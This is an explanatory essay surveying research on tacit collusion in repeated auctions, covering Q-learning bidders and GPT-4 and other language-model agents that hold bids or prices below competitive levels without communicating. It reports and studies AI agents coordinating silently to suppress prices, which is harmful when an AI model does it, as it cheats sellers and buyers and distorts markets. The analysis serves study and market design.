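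In a second-price auction with private values, a ring can designate the bidder with the highest value as the winner. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, note that this bidder then bids exactly as it would under competition, so the others have no reason to bid against it. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, finds that the second-price format greatly helps a ring even when its designated winner does not have the highest value.

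Even a scheme that is easy to sustain may be hard to find. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations each of first-price and second-price auctions, with two Q-learning bidders and a million auctions per simulation. Bids ended up at the competitive level in second-price auctions, but averaged 0.24 for an item worth 1 in first-price auctions. They attribute the difference to what happens after one bidder outbids the other. In a first-price auction, the winner gains by cutting its bid to just above its rival's, which helps both bids drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no such incentive to lower its bid.

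### What the bidders need to know and expect

The two-firm argument assumes that a firm notices when its rival cheats. This is hard when the firms share a low price and each learns only whether it won, because a coin toss decides each tie and a firm loses half of them even if neither cheats. Five losses in a row happen by chance one time in 32. Under rotation, a firm that loses on its own turn knows immediately that its rival cheated. So rotation requires less information than a shared price, though it requires more patience. The GPT-4 bidders that Fish and colleagues tested had enough information for either, since each saw its rival's bid after every auction.

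More information can make it harder for bidders to keep prices low. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let their Q-learning programs use the rival's bid to work out what every possible bid would have earned, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level. Each program learned immediately that its old low bid now lost, and stopped going back to that bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz caution that programs able to remember recent bids might use the same information to collude.

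The argument also works only if the firms don't know which week will be the last. If both know that it is week 300, they have no future profits to protect that week and will bid $10. Nothing they do in week 299 can then change what happens in week 300, so they will bid $10 in week 299 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. An experimenter who tells bidders how many rounds remain therefore removes the theoretical reason for holding back.

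The threat of retaliation must also be believable. Bidding $10 forever hurts both firms, but once one firm expects the other to bid $10, it cannot gain by bidding anything else, so carrying out the threat is consistent with self-interest. However, both firms would prefer to forgive and start again, and a firm that expects quick forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. If the firms share a low price and return to it after two weeks of competitive bidding, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.618. One week of retaliation is never enough, because the cheat gains $3 now and loses only $3 the next week. Experiments are needed to show whether language models retaliate at all.

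Finally, the firms must settle on the same scheme, because bidding $10 every week is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. To rotate, they also need to know who goes first. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest a simple rule in which both firms make the same bid in the first auction, chance picks the winner, and from then on the last winner lets the other firm win. *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions* (Blume and Heidhues, 2008) develops this idea in a model where strategies can refer to a particular bidder only after that bidder has won. Sufficiently patient bidders can then collude almost as profitably as they could without this restriction, but no collusion is possible if their strategies never identify past winners.

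Bidders can use their bids to send messages. Marshall and Marx describe US auctions of radio frequencies in which bids ran to hundreds of millions of dollars and bidders used the last three digits to signal to each other. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran repeated laboratory auctions with several items for sale at once, where keeping prices low could require signaling, dividing up the items or taking turns. Participants often kept prices low even though they could communicate only through their bids.

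## Suppressed bids in repeated first-price auctions

Fish and colleagues took an auction that Banchio and Skrzypacz had built for Q-learning programs and replaced the programs with GPT-4. The older experiment is a useful starting point because a Q-learning bidder is simple enough to follow step by step. The Q-learning programs also bid much lower than GPT-4 later did.

### Q-learning bidders settle on low bids

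Two programs bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. They can choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so the competitive benchmark is 0.95 in a second-price auction and either 0.90 or 0.95 in a first-price auction. For each possible bid, a program keeps an estimate of what that bid will earn, now and later. After every auction it updates the estimate for the bid it has just made:

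new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (profit from this auction + 0.99 × highest estimate for any bid)

The discount factor is 0.99, and the learning rate, which sets how fast new results replace old ones, is 0.05. A program nearly always makes the bid with the highest estimate, but early on it picks a bid at random in about 2.5% of auctions, and this share shrinks towards zero. All the estimates start higher than any bid could earn, so a bid's estimate falls after the program tries it, and the program ends up trying every bid.

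Second-price bids ended at the competitive level in every simulation. First-price bids ended at many different levels and averaged 0.24, so the first-price seller received only about a quarter of the item's value. (In a later passage, Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the average pair of first-price bids as 0.3 each.)

The two programs always ended up making equal bids. A program that keeps losing earns nothing, so it tries other bids until it wins some of the time. A coin toss decides ties, so the programs in these simulations share a low price but do not rotate bids.

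To test whether the programs got stuck at low bids only because they stopped experimenting too soon, the researchers ran 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped trying random bids. The programs still spent most of their time at low first-price bids, although they moved among several levels.

### How outbidding leads back to low bids

Suppose both programs are bidding 0.20. Each wins half the time and makes 0.40 per auction on average. Then one tries 0.25, wins every auction and makes 0.75 each time, so it switches to the higher bid. The other now earns nothing at 0.20 and starts trying other bids. If it also settles on 0.25, each again wins half the time but makes only 0.375 per auction on average.

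A program updates its estimates only for the bids it makes, so the first program's estimate for 0.20 still dates from when that bid earned 0.40. Once its estimate for 0.25 falls below that old estimate, it tries 0.20 again. Its rival then has a reason to lower its own bid to one step above 0.20, since that is the most profitable way to win a first-price auction. Eventually both programs make the same low bid again.

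In a second-price auction, a program that bids 0.25 against 0.20 pays 0.20, and it would pay the same if it bid 0.95. It gains nothing by lowering its bid, so the next tie tends to occur at a higher bid, until both programs bid the maximum.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others:

- The second-price auction might simply be easier, because one bid is best whatever the rival does. But the programs also bid competitively when the winner paid a price slightly above the second-highest bid, where no such bid exists. Low bids appeared gradually as the price moved closer to the winner's own bid.
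- First-price bidders might rarely stumble on a profitable higher bid. If both bid 0.35, only bids up to 0.65 improve on it in a first-price auction, whereas any higher bid does in a second-price one. When the researchers let the programs experiment only one step up or down, which removes most of this difference, the results barely changed.
- Second-price bidders might never discover how profitable low bids are. When the researchers started both programs at 0.40 and let them explore enough, the second-price bids rose back to the competitive level, and the first-price bids stayed low.

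Finally, they gave the programs an artificial tendency to try lower bids. Bids in second-price auctions then also ended up below the competitive level, as the explanation predicts.

The programs could have earned even more by sharing the item at 0.05, but the lowest bids looked unprofitable from the start. While both programs were still bidding at random, a bid of 0.50 won about half the time and a bid of 0.05 almost never won. Adding several bids below zero, which can never win, raised the win rate of a 0.05 bid in the random early auctions to almost 30%, and the programs settled on the lowest bids more often.

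Banchio and Skrzypacz call the low bids tacitly collusive. That label is debatable if tacit collusion requires bidding low because bidders expect rivals to react, since these programs cannot remember what a rival did in the previous auction. Rawat cites a distinction between genuine collusion, which learned punishments sustain, and spurious collusion, in which programs explore too little to find a better bid. The Q-learning bidders fit neither description well, because they don't learn to punish each other but do find the better bid, use it for a while and then drift back down.

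### Minimum prices and outside bidders

A minimum price of 0.20 helped the seller less than one might expect. It ruled out the lowest bids but did not raise the others, so the results were otherwise much like the original ones. Bids below the minimum also made the lowest valid bid look attractive early on, as the bids below zero had.

Outside competition had a larger effect. The researchers added a third bid, drawn at random between 0 and 1 in every auction. Two bidders that cooperated perfectly against it would both bid 0.50, which maximizes their chance of winning times their profit. The programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, which was still well below 0.95 but high enough to lose much of the possible gain from cooperating.

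Bids in the first-price auctions remained low even when the item was worth 1 to one program and 0.83 to the other. Bids in the second-price auctions gathered around 0.83, the price expected under competition.

### Why feedback restored competition

In another 500 simulations, the auctioneer also announced the lowest bid that would have won. The low bids almost disappeared because the programs could then update all their estimates at once. In the example, once both programs are bidding 0.25, the estimate for 0.20 falls sharply, and neither has a reason to return to it. Both programs sometimes moved to a lower bid while experimenting at random, but they then outbid each other one step at a time until they were back near the top.

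This result appears to support Google's decision to give bidders the same information. But the GPT-4 bidders had a record of past auctions as well as the feedback, so they could also notice and respond to a rival's higher bid, which these Q-learning programs could not do.

### Which features of an auction matter most

Rawat (March 2026 version) varied many features of simulated auctions at once to find which affect revenue most. The experiment closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's also used Q-learning bidders and an item worth 1 to every bidder. It combined high and low settings of ten features, including the auction format, the number of bidders, the minimum price and the discount factor. Rawat did 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions each and measured revenue over the last 1,000 auctions of each run.

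The number of bidders affected revenue most. Going from two to four raised revenue by 0.17, or 21% of the average. The competitive benchmark is about 1 in both cases, so the extra revenue comes from weaker suppression.

The discount factor had the second-largest effect on revenue. Revenue was 0.09 lower when the programs gave weight to future profits than when they considered only the current auction. A minimum price of 0.50 raised revenue by only 0.05.

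The auction format made almost no difference to average revenue, which was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The estimates also give little sign that this average hides a large effect in some settings. In the setting most like the original, with two patient bidders that update one bid at a time, Rawat's main estimated effects add up to a first-price shortfall of only about 0.02, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a shortfall of 0.71.

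Rawat's simulations do not reproduce the benefit of feedback either. Going by how the paper codes its settings, revenue in first-price auctions was about 0.03 lower when programs updated all their estimates at once than when they updated only one. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Rawat's programs had 11 possible bids instead of 19, bid in a tenth as many auctions, and started by choosing every bid at random. In half the runs, they could also base their bids on the previous winning bid. The very low bids in the original experiment may therefore depend on details of how the programs learn.

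Rawat also tested two contextual bandits, which estimate the profit from each bid using information about the current auction, and two pacing programs, which spread a budget over many auctions. With these, the auction format did affect the seller's earnings, but not always in the same direction. The table shows how much more or less the seller earned in first-price auctions.

| Bidding program | Bidders' values | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
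|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Always 1 | +1% |
| Q-learning | New in each auction | −11% |
| Contextual bandit (LinUCB) | New in each auction | −19% |
| Contextual bandit (Thompson sampling) | New in each auction | −9% |
| Pacing (multiplicative) | New in each auction | +9% |
| Pacing (proportional-integral) | New in each auction | +29% |

For the three programs with negative figures, equilibrium theory predicts equal revenue in the two formats. The bandits bid too low, and the seller loses up to 19%. The threat of retaliation cannot explain their low bids, because they give no weight to later auctions.

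For the pacing programs, budget size affected revenue more than any other factor. Quadrupling each bidder's budget raised revenue by 94% of the average with one program and 72% with the other. A seller who mistook tight budgets for collusion might switch to second-price auctions, which in these simulations would have reduced revenue further.

These results show that bidding programs can cost a seller a lot of money without any plan to hold back bids, and that a result for one kind of program may not apply to another. They don't predict what a language model will do.

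### The GPT-4 auctions

Fish and colleagues ran their auctions in March 2024 with GPT-4-0613. They had compared five models as the only seller in a market, and only this one found the most profitable price.

The researchers set the value v that both bidders placed on the item to 1, 3.2 or 10, in case the model treated small and large amounts differently. They ran the sequence of 300 auctions four times for each combination of value and prompt, with two prompts, for 24 runs in total. Both bidders in a run had the same prompt.

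Besides making long-run profit the top priority, both prompts told the model to explore many bidding strategies, including risky ones, and to settle on one only when it was confident that nothing else earned more. They differed in a single clause, which told the model what to keep in mind:

- The payment prompt stated that, for a bidder that wins, "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits".
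- The winning prompt stated that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction".

Both statements are true of every first-price auction, and neither mentions cooperation or rivals. But the payment clause may be more informative than the winning clause. The prompts never name the auction format, so the model has to infer from past results that a winner pays its own bid. The payment clause nearly states that rule, while the winning clause would also be true in a second-price auction.

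The paper's appendix includes the record of one bidder's first two auctions under the payment prompt, with an item worth $1. The bidder won the first auction with a bid of $0.90, and the feedback showed that $0.30 would have been enough. It noted that competition seemed low and cut its bid to $0.40 in the second auction, which it lost to a bid of $0.50. The cut resembles those in the Q-learning auctions, where a winner that has paid too much lowers its bid. However, GPT-4 cut its bid by $0.50 after a single result, while a Q-learning program needs many auctions to change its bidding.

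In the last 50 auctions of each run, bidders with the payment prompt often bid well below their value, while bidders with the winning prompt bid close to it. Average profit per auction was 0.115v for a bidder with the payment prompt and 0.006v for one with the winning prompt.

### What the seller lost

These profits are averages per bidder, because Fish and colleagues plot the two bidders in each run separately. Both bidders value the item at v, so the seller receives v minus their combined profit. That combined profit is highest, at almost v, when the bidders share the item at a price near zero.

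| | Payment prompt | Winning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per bidder | 0.115v | 0.006v |
| Combined profit | 0.230v | 0.012v |
| Seller's revenue | 0.770v | 0.988v |
| Share of the maximum combined profit | 23% | 1% |

Changing one clause in the bidders' instructions cut the seller's revenue by 22%. For an advertising slot worth $10 to both bidders, the seller would receive $9.88 under the winning prompt and $7.70 under the payment prompt.

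Rounding to the cent cannot explain the shortfall, because it can account for a gap of at most two cents between the price and the value. That is 2% for an item worth $1 and 0.2% for one worth $10.

The GPT-4 bidders still left most of the possible gain to the seller. They kept 23% of the item's value under the payment prompt, compared with 76% for the Q-learning bidders of Banchio and Skrzypacz. But the Q-learning bidders had a million auctions to reach that share, and GPT-4 had 300. GPT-4 also bid low even though it saw the lowest winning bid after each auction, the same information that had made the Q-learning bidders compete.

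### What could explain GPT-4's low bids

At an average price of 0.77v, each bidder could have earned more in the short run by slightly outbidding its rival. If the rival was bidding 0.77v, bidding a cent more would have won every auction and roughly doubled the bidder's profit, from 0.115v to almost 0.23v. Each bidder could see its rival's past bids, and after 250 auctions it had had many chances to try this. It may not have done so because the model predicted that the rival would respond.

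But different bidding patterns can produce the same average price. Bids might stay at 0.77v for 50 auctions, which would suggest restraint, or repeatedly climb to v and then collapse, which would look more like a series of price wars. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of retaliation and fear of price wars in their pricing experiments, where the models set prices for competing products, but did not repeat those tests for the auctions.

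The low bids might also be a habit unrelated to repetition. In Zhu and colleagues' one-shot auctions, GPT-4o bid 82% of its value on average. If two bidders did the same here, the seller would receive 0.82v, which would explain most of the shortfall. The habit would have to depend on the prompt, since GPT-4 bid close to its full value when the clause was about winning. That is plausible for a model that sometimes changes its bids when only the wording changes. Running the payment prompt in a single auction would help settle the question, but the experiment did not include this test.

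It also had no neutral prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 bids low unless reminded that high bids win, or competes unless reminded that low bids save money. If it bids low by default, a company could end up with suppressed bids without writing anything unusual in its instructions. If it competes by default, the problem would arise only with certain wording, though a company that wants to save money could easily use such wording.

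The researchers also did not pair a bidder given the payment prompt with one given the winning prompt. Competing companies are unlikely to write identical instructions, and a rival that bids close to v would leave a low bidder with almost nothing to win.

The sample is small, with 12 runs per prompt. To compare profits, the researchers used only one bidder from each run, because two bidders in the same run influence each other. The difference was still large enough that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. It is therefore fairly certain that the clause mattered, but the loss of 23% of the item's value is only a rough estimate for one model in one simple auction.

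The model is also several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated part of their work with GPT-5.2, but only for pricing. Over 21 runs with the prompt that had led to the higher prices with GPT-4, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and the 1.92 that a single owner of both firms would have charged. So GPT-5.2 also kept prices high. That doesn't mean a newer model would hold its bids down in an auction, where outbidding a rival by one cent wins the whole item and not just a larger share of the customers.

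The published results also don't show how the two GPT-4 bidders divided the auctions, because Fish and colleagues report average bids and profits but not the order in which the bidders won. If both bid 0.77v every time and a coin toss picks the winner, each earns 0.115v per auction on average. Each earns the same average if they take turns winning at 0.77v.

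## Turn-taking in who wins

A record of who won each auction would help distinguish bidders that always tie from bidders that take turns, but even a perfectly regular order of winners can arise without collusion.

### What makes a rotation

In the rotation scheme of Banchio and Skrzypacz, the bidder whose turn it is to win bids one step above the minimum, and the other bids the minimum. If the item is worth 1 and bid steps are 0.05, the winner bids 0.10 and the loser bids 0.05. The loser could instead bid 0.15, win the item and make a profit of 0.85. It gives up this profit because its own turn comes next and winning now would end the scheme.

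In bid rotation, a bidder that could profitably win now holds back because its turn will come. Winners can also alternate without this restraint if the losing bidder in each auction values the item less.

### When a coin toss picks the winner

Suppose two bidders both offer $6 for the $10 advertising slot in each of 300 auctions, and the auctioneer breaks each tie with a coin toss. Each bidder wins about 150 auctions. There are 299 pairs of consecutive auctions, and the winner changes in each pair with probability 1/2. The expected number of changes is therefore 149.5, with a standard deviation of √(299/4), or about 8.6.

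The bidders win equally often and the winner changes often, but there is no scheme for taking turns. The bidders may still be tacitly colluding on price, since $6 is well below the $10 benchmark. The win counts can't show whether they are, because two fully competitive bidders that draw new private values for every auction would also win about 150 times each, with about 150 changes of winner.

### When a habit picks the winner

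Suppose each bidder raises its bid by $1 after a loss and lowers it by $1 after a win. The slot is again worth $10 to both. Bidder A opens at $6 and bidder B at $5.

| Auction | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $5 | A | $6 |
| 2 | $5 | $6 | B | $6 |
| 3 | $6 | $5 | A | $6 |
| 4 | $5 | $6 | B | $6 |

The bidders alternate wins forever at a price of $6. Over 300 auctions the winner changes 299 times, 17 standard deviations more than the average for coin tosses. Bidder A offers $5 in the second auction because it won the first, and it would do the same if there were no third auction. Neither bidder is waiting for a turn, they have no agreement, and no threat keeps them alternating.

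The low price is also an accident of the opening bids. After every auction one bid rises by $1 and the other falls by $1, so the sum of the two bids never changes. The price would have stayed at $3 if the bidders had opened at $3 and $2, and at the competitive level if they had opened at $10 and $9.

The rule can produce what looks like retaliation. Suppose A breaks the rule once, by bidding $7 in the second auction, and then follows it again. A wins that auction and makes $3, but B raises its bid to $7 after losing, and the price stays at $7 from then on. A gains now and earns less later, as it would if B had punished it.

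Two bidders that copied each other's last bid would produce the same table, and so would two members of a ring who had agreed that one would bid $6 and the other $5, switching roles each time. Even a complete record of the bids isn't enough to tell whether habit, copying or an agreement produced them.

### What a count of winners can show

The next table compares several ways in which two bidders might divide 300 auctions.

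| How the winner comes about | Wins per bidder | Changes of winner |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss after every tie | about 150 | about 150 |
| Competition with new private values | about 150 | about 150 |
| Strict turns (A, B, A, B) | 150 | 299 |
| Turns in the order A, B, B, A | 150 | 150 |
| Raise after a loss, opening bids of $6 and $5 | 150 | 299 |
| Raise after a loss, both opening at $6 | 150 | about 225 |
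| A wins the first half, B the second | 150 | 1 |

The number of wins is about the same in every row, so the number of times the winner changes is more informative. A count near 299 rules out winners chosen by coin toss, but the pattern could be a rotation or a habit. Rotation is also possible when the count is near 150, the number expected by chance, because bidders who take turns in the order A, B, B, A produce about that many changes.

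*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal rewards can be poor evidence of turn-taking. In the paper's experiments, agents repeatedly compete for a prize that pays in full only if one agent claims it alone. If several but not all claim it, each of them gets a small fixed share, and if all claim it, nobody gets anything. Q-learning agents often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a common measure of fairness, which divides the lowest total reward by the highest. But they did worse than agents that moved at random on all six of the paper's measures of alternation.

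These measures score overlapping windows of consecutive rounds. With n agents, each window covers n rounds and gets the maximum score only if every agent wins exactly once. With two bidders and one winner per auction, the strictest measure is the share of pairs of consecutive auctions in which the winner changes. That share is about 50% if a coin toss decides each auction and 100% if the bidders strictly alternate.

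With three bidders, counting how often the winner changes is no longer enough to show whether all of them take turns. If A and B alternate and C never wins, the winner changes every time, but no three consecutive auctions have three different winners. If each bidder were equally likely to win each auction, an average of two in nine such windows would have three different winners.

Banchio and Skrzypacz left open how Q-learning bidders would behave if they remembered whether they won the last auction. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave some of their agents a memory of who had won the previous round, and those agents still scored below chance on turn-taking. However, their game is not an auction, and their measures also penalize ties, so a low score can mean that the agents kept tying rather than that one agent kept winning.

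Studies of human cartels look for more than changes of winner. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), for example, tests whether firms that have waited longer since their last win are more likely to bid lowest. The bidders that raise their bids after a loss would also pass this test, because the one that has waited longer always wins.

### Whether language models take turns in simple games

Most tests of turn-taking by language models use games with only two or three possible moves. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two options, and both do better if their choices match, but each prefers a different option. Players who meet repeatedly can share the benefit by alternating between the two, and people often do.

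In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023), GPT-4 did not alternate in any version of the game tested, but kept choosing the option it preferred. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but later tests don't clearly overturn it. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of repeated games, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. But the measure records only whether the players' choices match, so two players that choose the same option every time score perfectly without taking turns.

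People may also need favorable conditions to take turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two players both wanted the larger of two prizes and got nothing if they chose the same one. Turn-taking was much more common when the players could watch each other move towards a prize before committing. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction can't see each other's bids before committing, so they would have to work out whose turn it is from past results.

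*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tests turn-taking more directly. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played as competing firms that could each charge the regular price, run a promotion or start a price war. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both to run a promotion. In repeated play, they can do better by taking turns, with one promoting while the other charges the regular price. If either breaks the pattern, the other starts a price war for two rounds and then returns to taking turns.

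The firms could not exchange messages, but each prompt described the turn-taking scheme and told the model to strongly expect the other firm to follow it. The researchers ran 20 games of at least 200 rounds with each of three ways of choosing a move:

- The model chose its move directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off.
- The model first predicted the other firm's move and then chose its own, a method that had improved coordination in some of the games that Akata and colleagues studied.
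- The model guessed which strategy from a list the other firm was following. A program then simulated how each strategy on the list would do against it over many rounds, and played the best one.

In rounds 190 to 200, the firms followed the scheme 100% of the time with the planning program and 0% of the time with either of the simpler methods. When the researchers hid the payoffs, so that each firm had to learn them from noisy results, the rate fell to 75.9% with the planning program and was 0% and 3.6% with the simpler methods.

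Predicting only the next move is a poor basis for rotation, because holding back never raises a bidder's profit in the current round. The planning program accounted for the benefit of waiting by adding up profits over later rounds. But the rotation scheme was already on its list of strategies, and the prompt specified who should go first. The experiment therefore shows that a language model with the right software around it can keep to a rotation without communicating, but not that two models would start one on their own.

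### Switching without taking turns

Some language models alternate moves almost perfectly, but both players switch at the same time. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) paired copies of four small models in ten-round games with two possible moves, A and B. When the players could not exchange messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move from one round to the next 94.4% of the time, and Granite 3.3 8B did so 91.7% of the time. A player choosing moves independently at random would switch at most 50% of the time on average.

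In one of the games, Snowdrift, taking turns is sensible. If both players choose A, each gets 3 points, and if both choose B, neither gets any. If one chooses A and the other B, the one that chose A gets 1 point and the other gets 5. Two players that take turns choosing B therefore average 3 points each, the same as if both always chose A. If they switch at the same time, so that both choose A in one round and both choose B in the next, they average only 1.5.

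Both players switched moves every round in 583 of 600 Snowdrift games between Qwen models and in 526 of 599 between Granite models. But only 11.8% of these Qwen pairs and 20.3% of the Granite pairs made opposite moves. The rest alternated between A and B in step, so both players chose the same move each round and lost half the points they could have earned.

Even the pairs that made opposite moves were not necessarily taking turns. If both players switch every round out of habit, they will make opposite moves whenever their first moves differ. Results from another game, Harmony, suggest such a habit. In Harmony, A is the better move whatever the other player does, so players have no reason to alternate, yet both Qwen players switched every round in 591 of 600 games. Lorè and colleagues say a tendency to avoid repeating the last move would fit the pattern, but they did not test that explanation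 separately.

In an auction with only two allowed bids, two such models would tie every round if they opened with the same bid, and a coin toss would decide each winner. If they opened with different bids, they would take turns winning every round. The other two models in the study, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, switched much less often, so not all language models behave this way.

Retaliation can also make an advantage alternate between players. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes one 30-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two language models, playing without communicating, cooperated until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each then responded to the other's previous move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. A player that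 defects against a cooperator comes out ahead, so the advantage kept switching between them. By round 20 both had given up on cooperation, and they defected in every remaining round. This is a single game, but its record would have looked like turn-taking for a while, even though each player was responding to the other's last defection.

### Sharing a limited resource

In one negotiation study, agents rarely took turns even though they could talk and agree to do so. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents divide a pool of resources in four successive rounds. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3.5 Flash and could exchange up to five messages each before every decision. Each agent needed particular mixes of resources for its own projects. When those projects conflicted, the best joint result required one agent to give way,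 so taking turns would have been a natural way to share the gains.

In games where the projects stayed the same, the better-paid agent changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time. The agents alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of cases. If a coin toss had decided which agent earned more, these figures would have been 50% and 12.5%. The comparison is rough because some rounds had no better-paid agent. For example, in 15.7% of all rounds, the two agents together asked for more than the pool contained and both received nothing.

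The agents tended to repeat themselves rather than take turns. In games with unchanged projects, they made exactly the same joint allocation as before in 46.5% of rounds, which would keep the same agent ahead. They may not always have known who was ahead, because the game showed them each other's purchases but not each other's rewards. In half the study's games, the researchers also wiped one agent's memory after every round.

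In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), the agents could not communicate. Groups of three or four repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Too many agents requested it in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. If each agent had requested it at random, with probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, too many would have done so in about 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and 31% with four agents and two places.

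This is weaker evidence against turn-taking than it may seem. The agents saw how many of them had made a request but not which ones, so they could not easily follow an order. The scoring also took a point from any agent that stayed out when the resource was not overloaded, so an agent waiting its turn would have lost a point each time the others kept to the arrangement.

### Silent rotation in auctions

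No published study of sealed-bid auctions appears to report the order in which language models won when they could not communicate. Fish and colleagues come closest, having run such auctions with GPT-4, but they don't give the sequence of winners. They instructed the models to settle eventually on a specific strategy, which probably favored steady bids over bids that rise and fall as the models take turns winning.

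There is no direct evidence that language models silently rotate their bids, though nobody has shown that they don't. The low bids in the GPT-4 auctions aren't direct evidence of rotation, because a shared low price would explain them equally well and would require less patience from the bidders. Results from the simpler games give some reason to doubt that models would discover a rotation without help, but those games differ from auctions, and none of the results come from the strongest current models.

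The missing evidence would be easy to collect, since any program that runs such an auction has to determine the winner. The last 50 auctions of each run would be enough for a first check. The winner would change an average of 24.5 times, with a standard deviation of 3.5, if a coin toss decided each auction between two bidders, and 49 times if they strictly took turns.

A count near 49 in most runs would rule out chance but leave habit, copying and rotation as possible explanations. A count near 25 would rule out strict turn-taking, but not a less regular rotation in which a bidder's chances depend on its past wins. In either case, establishing rotation would still require showing that the losing bidder could have won at a profit and would stop holding back if it no longer expected a turn.

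## Procurement-style auctions, with and without messages

A bidder can also hold back by waiting. Suppose a delivery platform offers couriers $5 for a job and raises the offer by $1 a minute until somebody accepts. This is the procurement version of a Dutch auction, in which a seller starts at a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. If the job costs each of two couriers $5 in time and fuel, either could make $1 by accepting at $6. But if both always wait for $10 and a coin toss decides who gets the job, each makes $2.50 on average.

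Economists regard a Dutch auction as equivalent to a first-price auction, because each bidder in effect chooses one price in advance and gets that price if it wins. A courier that accepts at $9 while its rival waits for $10 makes $4 for certain, just as a supplier can win a tender by slightly undercutting a rival's sealed quote. The rival sees this and may accept sooner next time, so the couriers face the same choice between profit now and profit later as the two firms bidding for the advertising slot.

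### Language models that wait in silence

In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) had several language models bid in repeated Dutch auctions by deciding when to accept a payout posted by a platform. The bidders could not communicate. With few bidders, prices stayed systematically above the competitive level, but the models went back to competing as the number of bidders grew.

Tolety's theoretical model of the auction predicts this. It gives a threshold for sustaining collusion in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every bidder would find it worthwhile to carry out its threats. The simpler argument about sharing a low price also implies that collusion is harder in larger groups.

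However, adding bidders can lower prices for a purely statistical reason. Suppose each courier ignores its rivals, picks a payout between $5 and $10 at random, and accepts when the offer reaches it. The courier with the lowest number wins. The average payout is $6.67 with two couriers and $5.50 with nine. The price moves towards the $5 cost even though the couriers never colluded and choose their payouts the same way in both cases. The effect of group size is therefore consistent with tacit collusion but is weak evidence for it.

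How the models chose when to accept is more informative. Tolety found that some settled on a focal point, a choice that stands out enough for bidders to expect each other to make it. Others waited patiently, in line with the incentives in the theory. A model that accepts at $10 because it tends to pick round numbers would produce the first pattern without taking later auctions into account. Patience that increases with the incentive to collude is harder to explain as a habit.

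Tolety describes the results as the first evidence, to the author's knowledge, of tacit collusion by language models on the bidders' side of a market. That is debatable, since Fish and colleagues had already found low bids in their GPT-4 auctions, though they did not test for retaliation. Tolety also concludes that changing a market's structure can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities. This is convenient for auctioneers, because inviting more bidders is usually easier than controlling which software they use.

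### Trial-and-error suppliers in reverse auctions

Two experiments with simpler learning programs reached nearly opposite conclusions about silent collusion in procurement. Neither used language models.

*AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026) simulates two suppliers that compete for the same contract 100,000 times. The job costs them nothing, and they can quote 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The lower quote wins, and a tie splits the contract. Both suppliers use Q-learning and can base each quote on both quotes from the previous auction. The bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz had no such memory.

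Tai uses 1/6, the lowest quote that earns a profit, as the competitive benchmark. Over 100 repetitions, final quotes averaged about 0.6, with a fifth percentile of 0.5. Tai puts the price and the suppliers' profits at about three times the competitive level.

The coarse price steps exaggerate this ratio. If both suppliers quote 2/6, each earns 1/6 on average, and a supplier that undercuts to 1/6 also earns 1/6. Neither can gain by changing its quote, so 2/6 is an equilibrium in a single auction too. A quote of 0.6 is less than twice this competitive level.

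This problem does not arise with three suppliers. A three-way tie at 2/6 earns each supplier only 1/9, so undercutting is more profitable and 1/6 is the right benchmark. In Tai's auctions, adding a third supplier nearly halved the average quote, to about 2/6, which is still about twice the benchmark.

Tai also found signs of retaliation, though Tai calls the evidence only suggestive. In one run, the programs ended up quoting 2/3. The final table of responses shows that if one supplier had undercut to 1/2, the other would have quoted 1/6 in the next auction. The theory of tacit collusion relies on this kind of punishment. However, some responses to rare situations may be left over from early, random play. Each program has to learn 343 values, one for each of 7 quotes in each of 49 situations. Tai counts only 49 and concludes that the program tries each about 400 times in random experiments,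 but with 343 values the average is about 58.

*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) describes a game designed to resemble public tenders, in which most programs ended up competing. Each supplier chooses between a fair price and a price 30% higher. If all choose the higher price, they share the contract at that price. If any supplier chooses the fair price, those that chose the higher one get nothing. With two equal suppliers and a contract worth 1, each earns 0.25 when both choose the fair price and 0.325 when both choose the higher one. If only one chooses the fair price, it earns 0.5.

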